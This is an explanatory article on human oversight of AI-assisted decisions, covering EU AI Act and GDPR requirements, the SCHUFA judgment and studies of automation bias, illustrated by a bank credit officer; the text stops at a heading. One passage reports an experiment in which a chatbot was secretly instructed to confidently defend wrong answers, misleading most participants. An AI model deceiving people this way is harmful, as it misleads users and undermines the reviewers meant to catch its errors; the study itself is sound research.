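# Human oversight of AI-assisted decisions: how reviewers are swayed, and how outside conditions shape the result

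## What human oversight of an AI-assisted decision is, and what the law asks of it

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning people to monitor the system and intervene to reduce the risks of its use. Banks, employers, welfare offices and courts use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit or release before trial. Many laws permit this only if a person reviews the system's recommendations. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on people to supervise machines, and psychologists and engineers have studied that supervision for decades.

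Suppose a customer applies for a bank loan. The bank's AI system uses her income, debts and payment history to recommend granting or refusing it, perhaps with a score. A credit officer, the reviewer, reads the recommendation alongside her file and decides. If his decision differs from the recommendation, he overrides it. He changes who gets a loan only through overrides, so if he never overrides, the bank lends to the same people as it would if the system decided alone. That isn't a problem if the system is always right, but in that case the bank has little need for a reviewer.

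The bank can involve the credit officer at different points. In this example he is "in the loop", because the bank sends out no offer or refusal until he has acted. He would be "on the loop" if the system answered customers by itself while he watched the decisions and could halt or reverse them. The bank can also have people review decisions afterwards, by auditing a sample of last month's refusals or reopening a file when a customer complains. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adds checks before deployment. It treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before the output takes effect.

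### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Because oversight is deliberate, it needs an explicit assignment, training and a place in the organisation, so a cashier who happens to notice an odd refusal and mentions it to a colleague is not doing oversight.

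Several people may share the work of oversight. The credit officer on the loan desk does what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, which means correcting individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight would fall to a risk team that watches results over months and retrains the model when its performance drifts. Compliance oversight would fall to someone who enforces the regulations and contracts that bind the bank.

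Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe, and they set out three levels of ambition. At the lowest level, handover, the officer takes over when the system breaks down or meets a file outside its competence. Error detection is harder because he has to spot a wrong recommendation among many that look alike. At the most demanding level, synergy, he overrides wrong recommendations and leaves right ones alone well enough that he and the system together do better than either would alone.

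The credit officer fits awkwardly into this framework because he is both a user and an overseer. In the framework's radiology example, the clinicians who read scans with the AI's help are users, and a senior radiologist who audits their decisions is the overseer. The credit officer decides loans with the tool's help and must also check the tool. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two roles can conflict, using the example of a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfair rankings. She cannot do both if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

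### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz and colleagues take risk reduction as the main aim of oversight and argue that reviewers are effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the reviewer can make a relevant difference. A mere observer lacks it, and so does anyone who has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or, at the bank, an override that the back office routinely ignores. Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. The reviewer can be unsure of some things as long as he knows enough for the purpose.

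Self-control, which other writers might call agency, means that the overseer can choose any course open to him and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep can take this ability away, and so can tedium, for example when monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means that he wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer of university admissions who has the power, knowledge and self-control, but makes matters worse by deliberately overwriting high rankings for people of colour.

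Causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount, on this account, to moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues therefore put their view as a formula: effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. One consequence is uncomfortable for employers. A bank that gives its officer no usable file, or no real power to depart from the score, cannot hold him morally responsible for the bad decisions that follow. (Legal responsibility is another matter, and Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their account as a blueprint for it.)

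All four conditions come in degrees, so "effective" means effective enough in a given setting. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough. Epistemic access looks like the hardest of the four to secure. To override well, the officer has to know that this particular recommendation is wrong, and if the bank could reliably tell him that, it would have little need for his review. Good intentions are hard to secure for a different reason. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and research on work design, concedes that designers may not be able to stop a reviewer with bad intentions, though they can make good intentions more likely by making the job motivating.

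The two accounts are compatible, but a bank would use them at different times. It can check before the first application whether its officers have authority, information and training. To learn whether harms have fallen, it has to measure them, and they may not have fallen even if the officers have all three.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk uses, including employment, education, law enforcement and credit assessment. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

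The Act splits the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for private use, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. If a software company sells the bank its loan model, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both.

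Article 14 mostly concerns how the provider builds the system. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and its context of use. The provider may build them into the system, identify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

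Article 14(4) then lists what the system must enable the reviewer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The credit officer must be able to:

- understand what the loan model can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than its reliability warrants;
- interpret the output correctly;
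- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The law requires only that the reviewer be in a position "to remain aware" of automation bias. The paragraph does not require anyone to show that an aware reviewer relies less on the system. Sterz and colleagues find this item out of place in an otherwise technical and operational list, since exhaustion, low motivation and other biases would also deserve mention. They also note that the list covers the system's output but not its input. An officer may read a score correctly without knowing that the income figure behind it is two years old.

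Article 14(5) also bars deployers of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where that law treats two-person verification as disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty. The requirement does not apply to loans, so one officer is enough.

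Article 26 sets out the deployer's obligations. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an unofficial copy of the consolidated text, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions and make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. The bank can largely decide how to organise the reviewers' work, since Article 26 sets no minimum time per file and no maximum number of files per day.

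A financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law counts as having met the AI Act's duty to monitor the system, but not the duty to assign competent reviewers. Article 27 also requires deployers of credit-assessment systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, and the assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight.

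Sterz and colleagues compared a near-final version of the Act with their four conditions. The table applies their comparison to the loan desk.

| Condition | For the credit officer | Closest provisions in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | His override takes effect | Power to override and to stop the system, Article 14(4)(d) and (e); authority, Article 26(2) |
| Epistemic access | He has the file and understands the score | Understanding and interpretation, Article 14(4)(a) and (c); awareness of automation bias, 14(4)(b); competence and training, Article 26(2) |
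| Self-control | He stays attentive and can act on his own judgment | Article 14(4)(b), (d) and (e) |
| Fitting intentions | He wants to prevent wrongful refusals and bad loans | Little direct equivalent; the fines in Article 99 give organisations an incentive to comply |

None of these duties binds a bank yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force a week earlier and postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for the product-related systems under Annex I. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses postponed to December 2027. The Omnibus did not change the wording on reviewers. The European Commission's *Article 26* page from May 2026, before the Omnibus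 took effect, has the same sentence on competence, training, authority and support.

The Act will also apply to most high-risk systems already in service on the starting date only if their design changes significantly from then on, and this limit may matter as much as the delay. If a bank introduces a loan model in early 2027 and leaves it unchanged, the oversight rules might not apply to it for years. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

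### "Solely" automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the loan desk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a bank relies on contract or consent, the customer still has the right to obtain human intervention, to give her view and to contest the decision.

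Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a credit officer signs off every refusal, the bank can argue that the article does not apply. Data protection authorities noticed this loophole early. Green (2022) records in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the EU's Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of national authorities, wanted human involvement to be more than "a token gesture", and that the UK regulator wrote that a rubber stamp does not take a decision outside the article. The EDPS goes further and says that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. It offers this as a point about practice and says it is not interpreting the law.

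The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for the probability that a person will meet their payment obligations. A lender turned down an applicant after receiving such a score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the figure. SCHUFA answered in general terms and added that it only supplied information and that the lenders took the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as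 the decision, because the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant and the bank could not explain it without knowing how it was produced.

So a credit score can fall under Article 22 even when a human makes the final decision. The case concerned a score from an outside agency, and its reasoning is less certain to apply when a bank uses its own model and its own officer. But the same question can easily be asked about how strongly the officer draws on the model's output, and a bank whose officers almost never depart from the recommendation would struggle to show that they do not draw on it strongly.

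The 2026 Omnibus amends the AI Act and two regulations on aviation safety and machinery, but leaves Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate package on data rules, to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are lawful. Under that draft, a bank could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

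### The wider family of policies

Many other governments have written similar rules. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government, and sorted them by their central principle. Some, including the GDPR, also bind private companies.

Twenty passed or proposed laws restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Kenya and Argentina prohibit such decisions by default, much as the GDPR does, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but give the people affected certain protections. Twelve of the laws expressly let a person ask for human intervention after the decision, so the person has to start the review and may already have been harmed, for example by being refused a loan.

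Fourteen documents stress human discretion. A Canadian directive requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact. Arnold Ventures, which developed a risk score that American judges use before trial, stresses that judges are "not required" to follow it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court accepted the use of a risk score in sentencing, reasoning that judges keep discretion over how to use it.

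The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, largely because a nominal human presence is easy to arrange. A Washington State law, for instance, requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that involve face recognition. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely. Green finds three common elements: the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, must understand how the algorithm works, and must weigh all the relevant information without relying on the algorithm's advice. These roughly match causal power, epistemic access and self-control. As in the AI Act, the reviewer's intentions play little part.

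The counts describe only the documents Green collected and should not be generalised to laws worldwide. He found the documents through searches, academic literature and news stories, and deliberately sought material on two disputed kinds of tool, criminal-justice risk scores and a child-welfare screening system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Ten of the fourteen discretion documents come from that targeted search. The typology does not depend on those proportions, though, and its three kinds of rule are also easy to recognise in EU law.

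Green, who is sharply critical of these policies, interprets them as an attempt to combine an algorithm's accuracy and consistency with the judgment of a person who can look at the individual case. At the bank, that means relying on the credit officer to notice when the system has misread a payment history, when it marks down applicants from one neighbourhood for no good reason, and when a customer's circumstances, such as a recent divorce or a first year of self-employment, are unlike anything in the system's training data.

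## How a recommendation sways the person reviewing it

A credit officer has usually seen the AI's recommendation before he opens a file. The recommendation can affect whether he opens the file at all, what he looks for in it, and how he interprets what he finds. Researchers first described this effect in aviation and have since found it in experiments with radiologists, other physicians and members of the public.

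### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated outputs undue weight, which makes reviewers neglect contrary information or their own checks. Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to stay aware of it. In an early description, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote in 1996 that people use automated aids as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing" (quoted in Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). At the bank, this means the reviewer relies on the recommendation instead of reading the file.

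The bias leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. A commission error is following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. The credit officer makes one if he confirms a refusal even though the customer's file contains proof that the system misread her debts. An omission error is failing to act because the system did not prompt any action. Suppose the bank's system marks files that contain suspicious documents. The officer makes an omission error if the system misses a forged payslip and he doesn't look at the payslips because the file has no mark.

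The definition requires contradicting information to be available. If nothing the officer could have consulted would have revealed the mistake, he was misinformed, and calling him biased doesn't explain his error. The two errors are also harder to tell apart at a loan desk than in a cockpit, because the system gives a recommendation on every file. If it recommends granting a loan on a forged payslip and the officer approves it, he has both followed bad advice and missed something the system failed to flag.

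Much of the later work builds on an experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Participants did a simulated flight task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to events. Some had a computer aid that monitored the same gauges and recommended actions, and others worked without it. The aid was very reliable but made a few mistakes, while the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, participants followed it in about 65% of cases. The comparison group makes the first result persuasive, because people could evidently do the task without the aid and did it worse with it.

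### Two officers and one wrong refusal

Suppose the system recommends refusing a customer credit because its records show an unpaid debt of €4,000. She repaid the debt last year, and a letter in her file confirms it. Two credit officers, Anna and Ben, review the case. Ben sees the word "refuse" and confirms the refusal without opening the file. Anna reads the letter and notices that its account number differs by one digit from the number in the debt record. She decides that the letter must concern another loan and confirms the refusal too, so the bank's log shows identical entries for the two reviews.

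Ben's decision is a clear commission error, unless the system is so reliable that skipping the file was reasonable. Anna's is harder to classify because she looked at the contrary evidence and misjudged it, which reviewers also do when no machine is involved. The bank can't tell whether the recommendation swayed her without knowing how she would have read the letter on her own. If she would have called the lender about the odd digit, the recommendation affected her decision too, even though she checked.

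Ben may also be complacent. After months without trouble, he has stopped opening files. Complacency is monitoring a system too loosely, while automation bias is giving its output too much weight in a decision. Ben's inattention causes no errors when the system is right, so it shows up in the bank's error figures only when the system fails. The two problems overlap in practice, and inattention is an obvious cause of omission errors.

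Anchoring is a more general tendency to stay close to the first number or verdict one sees, even if it doesn't come from a machine or a credible source. Anna might have read the letter in the same way if a colleague had pencilled "refuse" on the folder. Schlicker and colleagues describe how an AI output can anchor a physician, who then looks for signs that confirm it. If anchoring is the main problem, it should help to let Anna form a view before she sees the recommendation, but she may still change her view afterwards if she believes that the system knows better than she does.

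Ben's trust would be justified if he knew from the bank's own tests that the system was almost never wrong on such files, and that reading them would rarely reveal its mistakes. The outcome of one file can't show whether his trust is justified, because that depends on the system's record and on how much a check would add.

Asking reviewers why they changed their minds can help tell these cases apart. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their rating, the reasons were fairly evenly divided between noticing something they had overlooked because the AI pointed it out, trusting the AI more than their first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. Changing a rating because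 the AI pointed out something overlooked can be good reviewing, since AI tools are partly meant to prompt a second look. But a resident who becomes more confident without seeing anything new has only been reassured. The residents reported these reasons themselves, and people do not always know what influenced them.

### Why reviewers give way

The simplest explanation is that agreeing takes less effort. A reviewer can confirm a recommendation with a click, but overriding it takes reading, thought and often a written reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so required extra work. So a bank that requires its officers to justify overrides but not confirmations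 is pushing them toward the system's answer.

Reviewers may also assume that the system is more expert than they are. In the same experiment, people with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer errors. The assumption is often reasonable, since a loan model was trained on far more loans than any officer will see. It becomes a problem when an officer applies it to files the model handles badly, or keeps making it after the model's performance has deteriorated.

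Third, a recommendation affects how the reviewer searches for evidence. Once Anna has seen "refuse", she has a hypothesis, and the late payments in the file fit it. She can stop reading when she has found enough to support the refusal. If she had started without a recommendation, she might have seen the same late payments as one bad winter in an otherwise sound history. This can happen even to a conscientious officer who spends half an hour on each file, so time spent is a poor measure of how independently an officer decides.

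Responsibility can also become diffuse. Ben may feel that the system has made the decision and that he only processes it, while the people who built the system assume that he will catch its mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested part of this explanation in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants who were made accountable for overall performance or for accurate decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. The study also suggested that omission errors came from lapses in vigilance, while commission errors came from a failure to take information into account combined with a belief that the aid's judgment was superior. A bank would therefore have to treat the two differently, because an alert officer may still defer to the system.

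### Measuring the pull of advice

Psychologists who study advice often ask people for an estimate, show them someone else's, and then let them revise. The weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose Anna reads a file and estimates the risk of default at 10%. She then sees the system's estimate of 30% and revises hers to 25%. Her weight of advice is (25 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.75, meaning she moved three quarters of the way to the system's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored that estimate, and 1 means she adopted it. The formula fails if she and the system agree from the start, because the denominator is then zero. It also needs an initial estimate, so it can't be used when an officer sees the system's score before making one. When the decision is "grant" or "refuse" rather than a number, researchers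 can only count how often people switch.

A weight of 0.75 may look like too much deference, but the figure alone does not say so. If Anna's errors and the system's are independent and neither leans in one direction, the combination with the smallest expected squared error gives the advice a weight of

(variance of Anna's errors) ÷ (variance of Anna's errors + variance of the system's errors).

If her typical error is twice as large as the system's, her variance is four times as large and the best weight for the system's advice is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. A weight of 0.75 would then be slightly too low, a mild case of algorithm aversion. This calculation also assumes independent errors, which overstates the value of her estimate. She and the system use much the same records, so misleading information in them is likely to skew both estimates. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight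 for the advice rises to 1, and her own estimate adds nothing. She improves on the system only if she has information it lacks, or at least makes errors on different files.

### A score can change what the officer cares about

The weight of advice measures only how much a recommendation changes an estimate. A lender must also decide how much risk to accept and how to balance it against other considerations. A public lender might accept a 20% risk of default because the customer needs to repair her roof. If a prominent risk score makes the loan officer think mostly about default, he may refuse her at the same 20% risk. He may do so without having accepted any wrong advice, and his estimate of the risk may even be more accurate than before.

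*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Distort Human Decision-Making in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes a study in which 2,140 laypeople made simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or granting government loans, with or without an algorithm's risk assessment. In the loan setting, the assessment made participants more averse to risk, and this shift alone reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. In the pretrial setting, it made them respond more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. These shifts counteracted the benefit of more accurate predictions.

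The participants were not officials and nobody's loan depended on them, so the percentages do not predict what would happen at a bank. The mechanism still matters for oversight because comparing the system's predictions with what later happened would not reveal it. A bank could find that its officers had become better at predicting default without noticing that they had also become less willing to lend.

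AI can similarly influence people's opinions when it helps them write. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which a writing assistant moved people toward the opinions it suggested, both in what they wrote and in what they believed. A loan officer who lets an AI draft his reasons for a refusal might therefore come to find them convincing, although nobody has tested this on loan files.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

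Professional training does not remove the effect. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the category. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

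| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the group sizes and reports that the very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average. They resisted wrong suggestions better than the others but still got more than half of those images wrong. Their accuracy of 45.5% is an imprecise estimate because the group had only five readers. Inexperienced readers were more likely than the other two groups to follow suggestions that overstated the category, an error that could expose a healthy woman to unnecessary tests.

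The large gap between the last two columns overstates the harm that a tool like this would do, because it compares performance with right and wrong suggestions rather than with and without advice. A radiologist who scores 80% with good suggestions and 20% with bad ones might have scored anything in between alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how readers respond to advice presented as coming from an algorithm, and its results cannot be applied directly to a tool in use. False suggestions were also frequent, at 12 in 40.

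That review still finds the internal comparison strong because the same radiologists read under both conditions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that supplies some of the missing baseline. Wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below what it was without them, while correct recommendations improved it greatly.

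### Physicians working with a system that fails

A deployed system can also work well for months and then deteriorate, for example because the incoming data change. Schlicker and colleagues simulated this by having 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of a purported AI tool. The experimenters told participants beforehand that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation. They then set its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture that didn't match the sound, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

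Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened, gave their own classification and a confidence rating, then saw the recommendation and could revise. This second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which is meant to make people think before they can rely on the AI.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the group that judged first, the classifications people made before seeing the recommendation did not get significantly worse from block to block, so harder sounds cannot explain the decline. In the second, third and fourth blocks, participants did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided. They caught some of the AI's errors but changed correct judgments to match others.

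Committing to an answer before seeing the AI did not help. In the final block, the group that committed first scored 52% and the group that saw the AI first scored 65%, the opposite of what the experimenters had predicted. The interaction between group and block was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but each group had only 24 people and individual scores varied widely. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the gap in the final block is about 1.7 times its standard error, which chance could produce. It is therefore safer to conclude that committing first failed to protect people than that it harmed them.

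This result seems to fit assumed expertise better than anchoring. If participants had merely stuck to the first thing they saw, those who had already written down their own answer should have resisted better. Participants seem instead to have doubted themselves. Their confidence in their unaided classifications fell over the blocks, and sooner than their trust in the AI, although those classifications were no less accurate. Trust across both groups fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale while the system went from nearly always right to always wrong. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgment when the system's answer differed from theirs.

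Few participants noticed the malfunction. When asked an open question afterwards, 12.5% mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked specifically about changes in the system. This is a problem for any law that relies on reviewers to watch for anomalies, as Article 14 of the AI Act does. A loan officer reviews one file after another, often without learning how the loans turned out, and so has little information for detecting a trend. Noticing the malfunction was easier in the experiment than it would be in practice because a real system would seldom fail so completely within 40 cases, but it was also harder because participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information.

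### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that automation bias, which they say refers to particular errors, is too narrow to describe how people now use chatbots. They propose the term "cognitive surrender" for a wider disposition to depend on the machine, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny, as if it were their own. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined task, such as a sum to a calculator, and goes on reasoning with the result. A loan officer who asks an AI to total a customer's debts is offloading, while one who asks it whether to lend and copies the answer is surrendering.

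Their experiments used seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind and the right one takes some thought. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and confidently defend the tempting wrong one on others. Participants consulted it on a little over half the puzzles. They followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. Those with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for those without it, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

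A later experiment with 450 people tested whether motivation would help. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. As a baseline, all participants also answered one puzzle without the chatbot.

| Condition | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
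| Later experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 20% of the time. Payment and feedback raised this to 42%. Everyone's accuracy improved, but people were still much less accurate with wrong advice than when they worked alone. In another experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced accuracy but did not reliably change how selectively people followed the chatbot.

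The 80% figure includes some participants who would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and more than half the answers in the unaided group were wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 31% is a better measure of the harm, though it includes the puzzles on which nobody opened the chat. Another weakness is that the experiments record whose answer people gave but do not directly show whether someone surrendered or thought about the chatbot's explanation and found it persuasive. The wrong answers came with a short rationale, which could have misled even a careful reader if it seemed plausible.

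Shaw and Nave's experiments show that people will let a fallible chatbot override reasoning they are capable of, and that they feel more confident afterwards. Shaw and Nave also propose a broader theory, which treats AI as a "System 3" alongside the fast intuition and slow deliberation that psychologists call Systems 1 and 2. Wharton Executive Education (2026) summarises them as holding that AI now influences decisions as much as either of those systems, but experiments on seven puzzles cannot establish that.

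### How much the effect varies

Bengio and colleagues conclude that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. Romeo and Conti (2025) reach a similar view in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration*, a review of 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025. They add the reviewer's expertise, knowledge of AI and thinking style, how trust develops over time, and how hard it is to verify an output.

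*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check independently. A loan officer, for example, can check a customer's stated income against a payslip in a minute, but he cannot check a predicted 30% risk of default, because the prediction could be sound whether or not the customer defaults. He therefore depends most on the system for the judgment he is supposed to review.

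The effect of expertise has been less consistent. Expertise protected the radiologists somewhat, but professional experience made no difference among the physicians who listened to heart sounds. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence were less likely to.

The interface determines what the officer sees, in what order, and how much work an override takes. A fluent written justification may be more persuasive than a bare score. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that generative models worsen automation bias because they sound more confident than their output warrants, but notes that the studies it reviewed did not test this directly.

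Some reviewers defer to the system, but others discount it after seeing it err, and others follow it mainly when it agrees with what they already believed. An average acceptance rate can obscure these differences among officers in the same office.

### Is it irrational to follow a system that is usually right?

Ben is arguably behaving sensibly. If the system is right more often than he is, and he cannot tell which of its recommendations are wrong, he will make the fewest mistakes by accepting them all. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be optimal.

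Some of the experiments support him. In the first block of heart sounds, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants who worked with it only 81%, so they would have done better to copy it. In the mammography experiment, someone who accepted every suggestion on the 40 test images would have been right on 28 of them, or 70%. If the published rates apply to those images, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% and the very experienced on about 71%, so even the very experienced did barely better than someone who accepted every suggestion.

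Suppose the loan model is right on 95 files out of 100, and that a wrongful refusal is as bad as a bad loan. Before Ben reads a file, the odds are 19 to 1 that the recommendation is correct. He should override it only if he finds evidence that is more than 19 times as likely to appear in a file the model got wrong as in one it got right. A feeling that the customer seems dependable is far too weak to justify an override, but a letter confirming that she repaid the debt on which the refusal rests is almost certainly strong enough.

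The defence so far justifies Ben's willingness to accept the recommendation, but not his failure to look for the letter. That depends on whether looking saves more than it costs. Suppose a check uses €15 of his time and catches half the errors, and each error costs the bank and the customer €1,000 between them. If there are 5 errors in 100 files, a check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × €1,000 = €25 on average, so it is worth making. If there is only 1, a check saves €5, which is less than it costs. A bank can estimate these quantities, and if it finds that checks cost more than they save, it should say so openly and stop describing Ben as a safeguard. Its estimate should include the harm to a customer who wrongly loses a loan, though the bank has less reason to count that harm than she does.

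The defence fails for the flight simulator because participants could check gauges that were always right, so the aid's past reliability could not justify following it when it contradicted them. The defence is stronger for the other studies, where people had good reason to trust the advice. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row, the physicians read that the AI was 96% accurate, and the puzzle-solvers used a well-known chatbot and, in the first experiment, got no feedback. To call their initial deference a bias, one would have to show that they gave the advice more weight than this information warranted, and a high rate of following wrong answers does not show that.

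But a system's reliability changes, and a rational reviewer's trust has to change with it. The physicians' trust barely changed as the system's reliability collapsed. Even the puzzle-solvers who learned after each answer whether it was correct still followed most of the wrong advice they asked for, although seven puzzles gave them little time to learn. The case for always accepting a system's recommendations is only as strong as the latest evidence that the system works. The officer who always accepts them produces no new evidence, because his decisions agree with the system whether it is right or wrong.

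If his defender is right that the best Ben can do is accept every recommendation, the bank would make the same decisions without him. The law puts him there to catch the files the system gets wrong. Accepting every recommendation is sensible on average, but it doesn't protect the customers in those files.

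## How reviewers' own preferences and prejudices enter the decision

A credit officer who overrides a system's recommendations may help customers it has misjudged, or he may act on his own likes and dislikes. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society, gives two good reasons for a risk analyst to correct an automated refusal. The applicant's income may have changed suddenly because of parental benefits, or she may own property that could secure the loan. An officer could look for such reasons only for customers he likes, without breaking a rule in any single case.

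Officials who apply public policy to individuals face a similar difficulty even without AI, because they must treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances. Green cites Lipsky, a scholar of bureaucracy, who called this an "essential paradox."

### Three routes to a biased outcome

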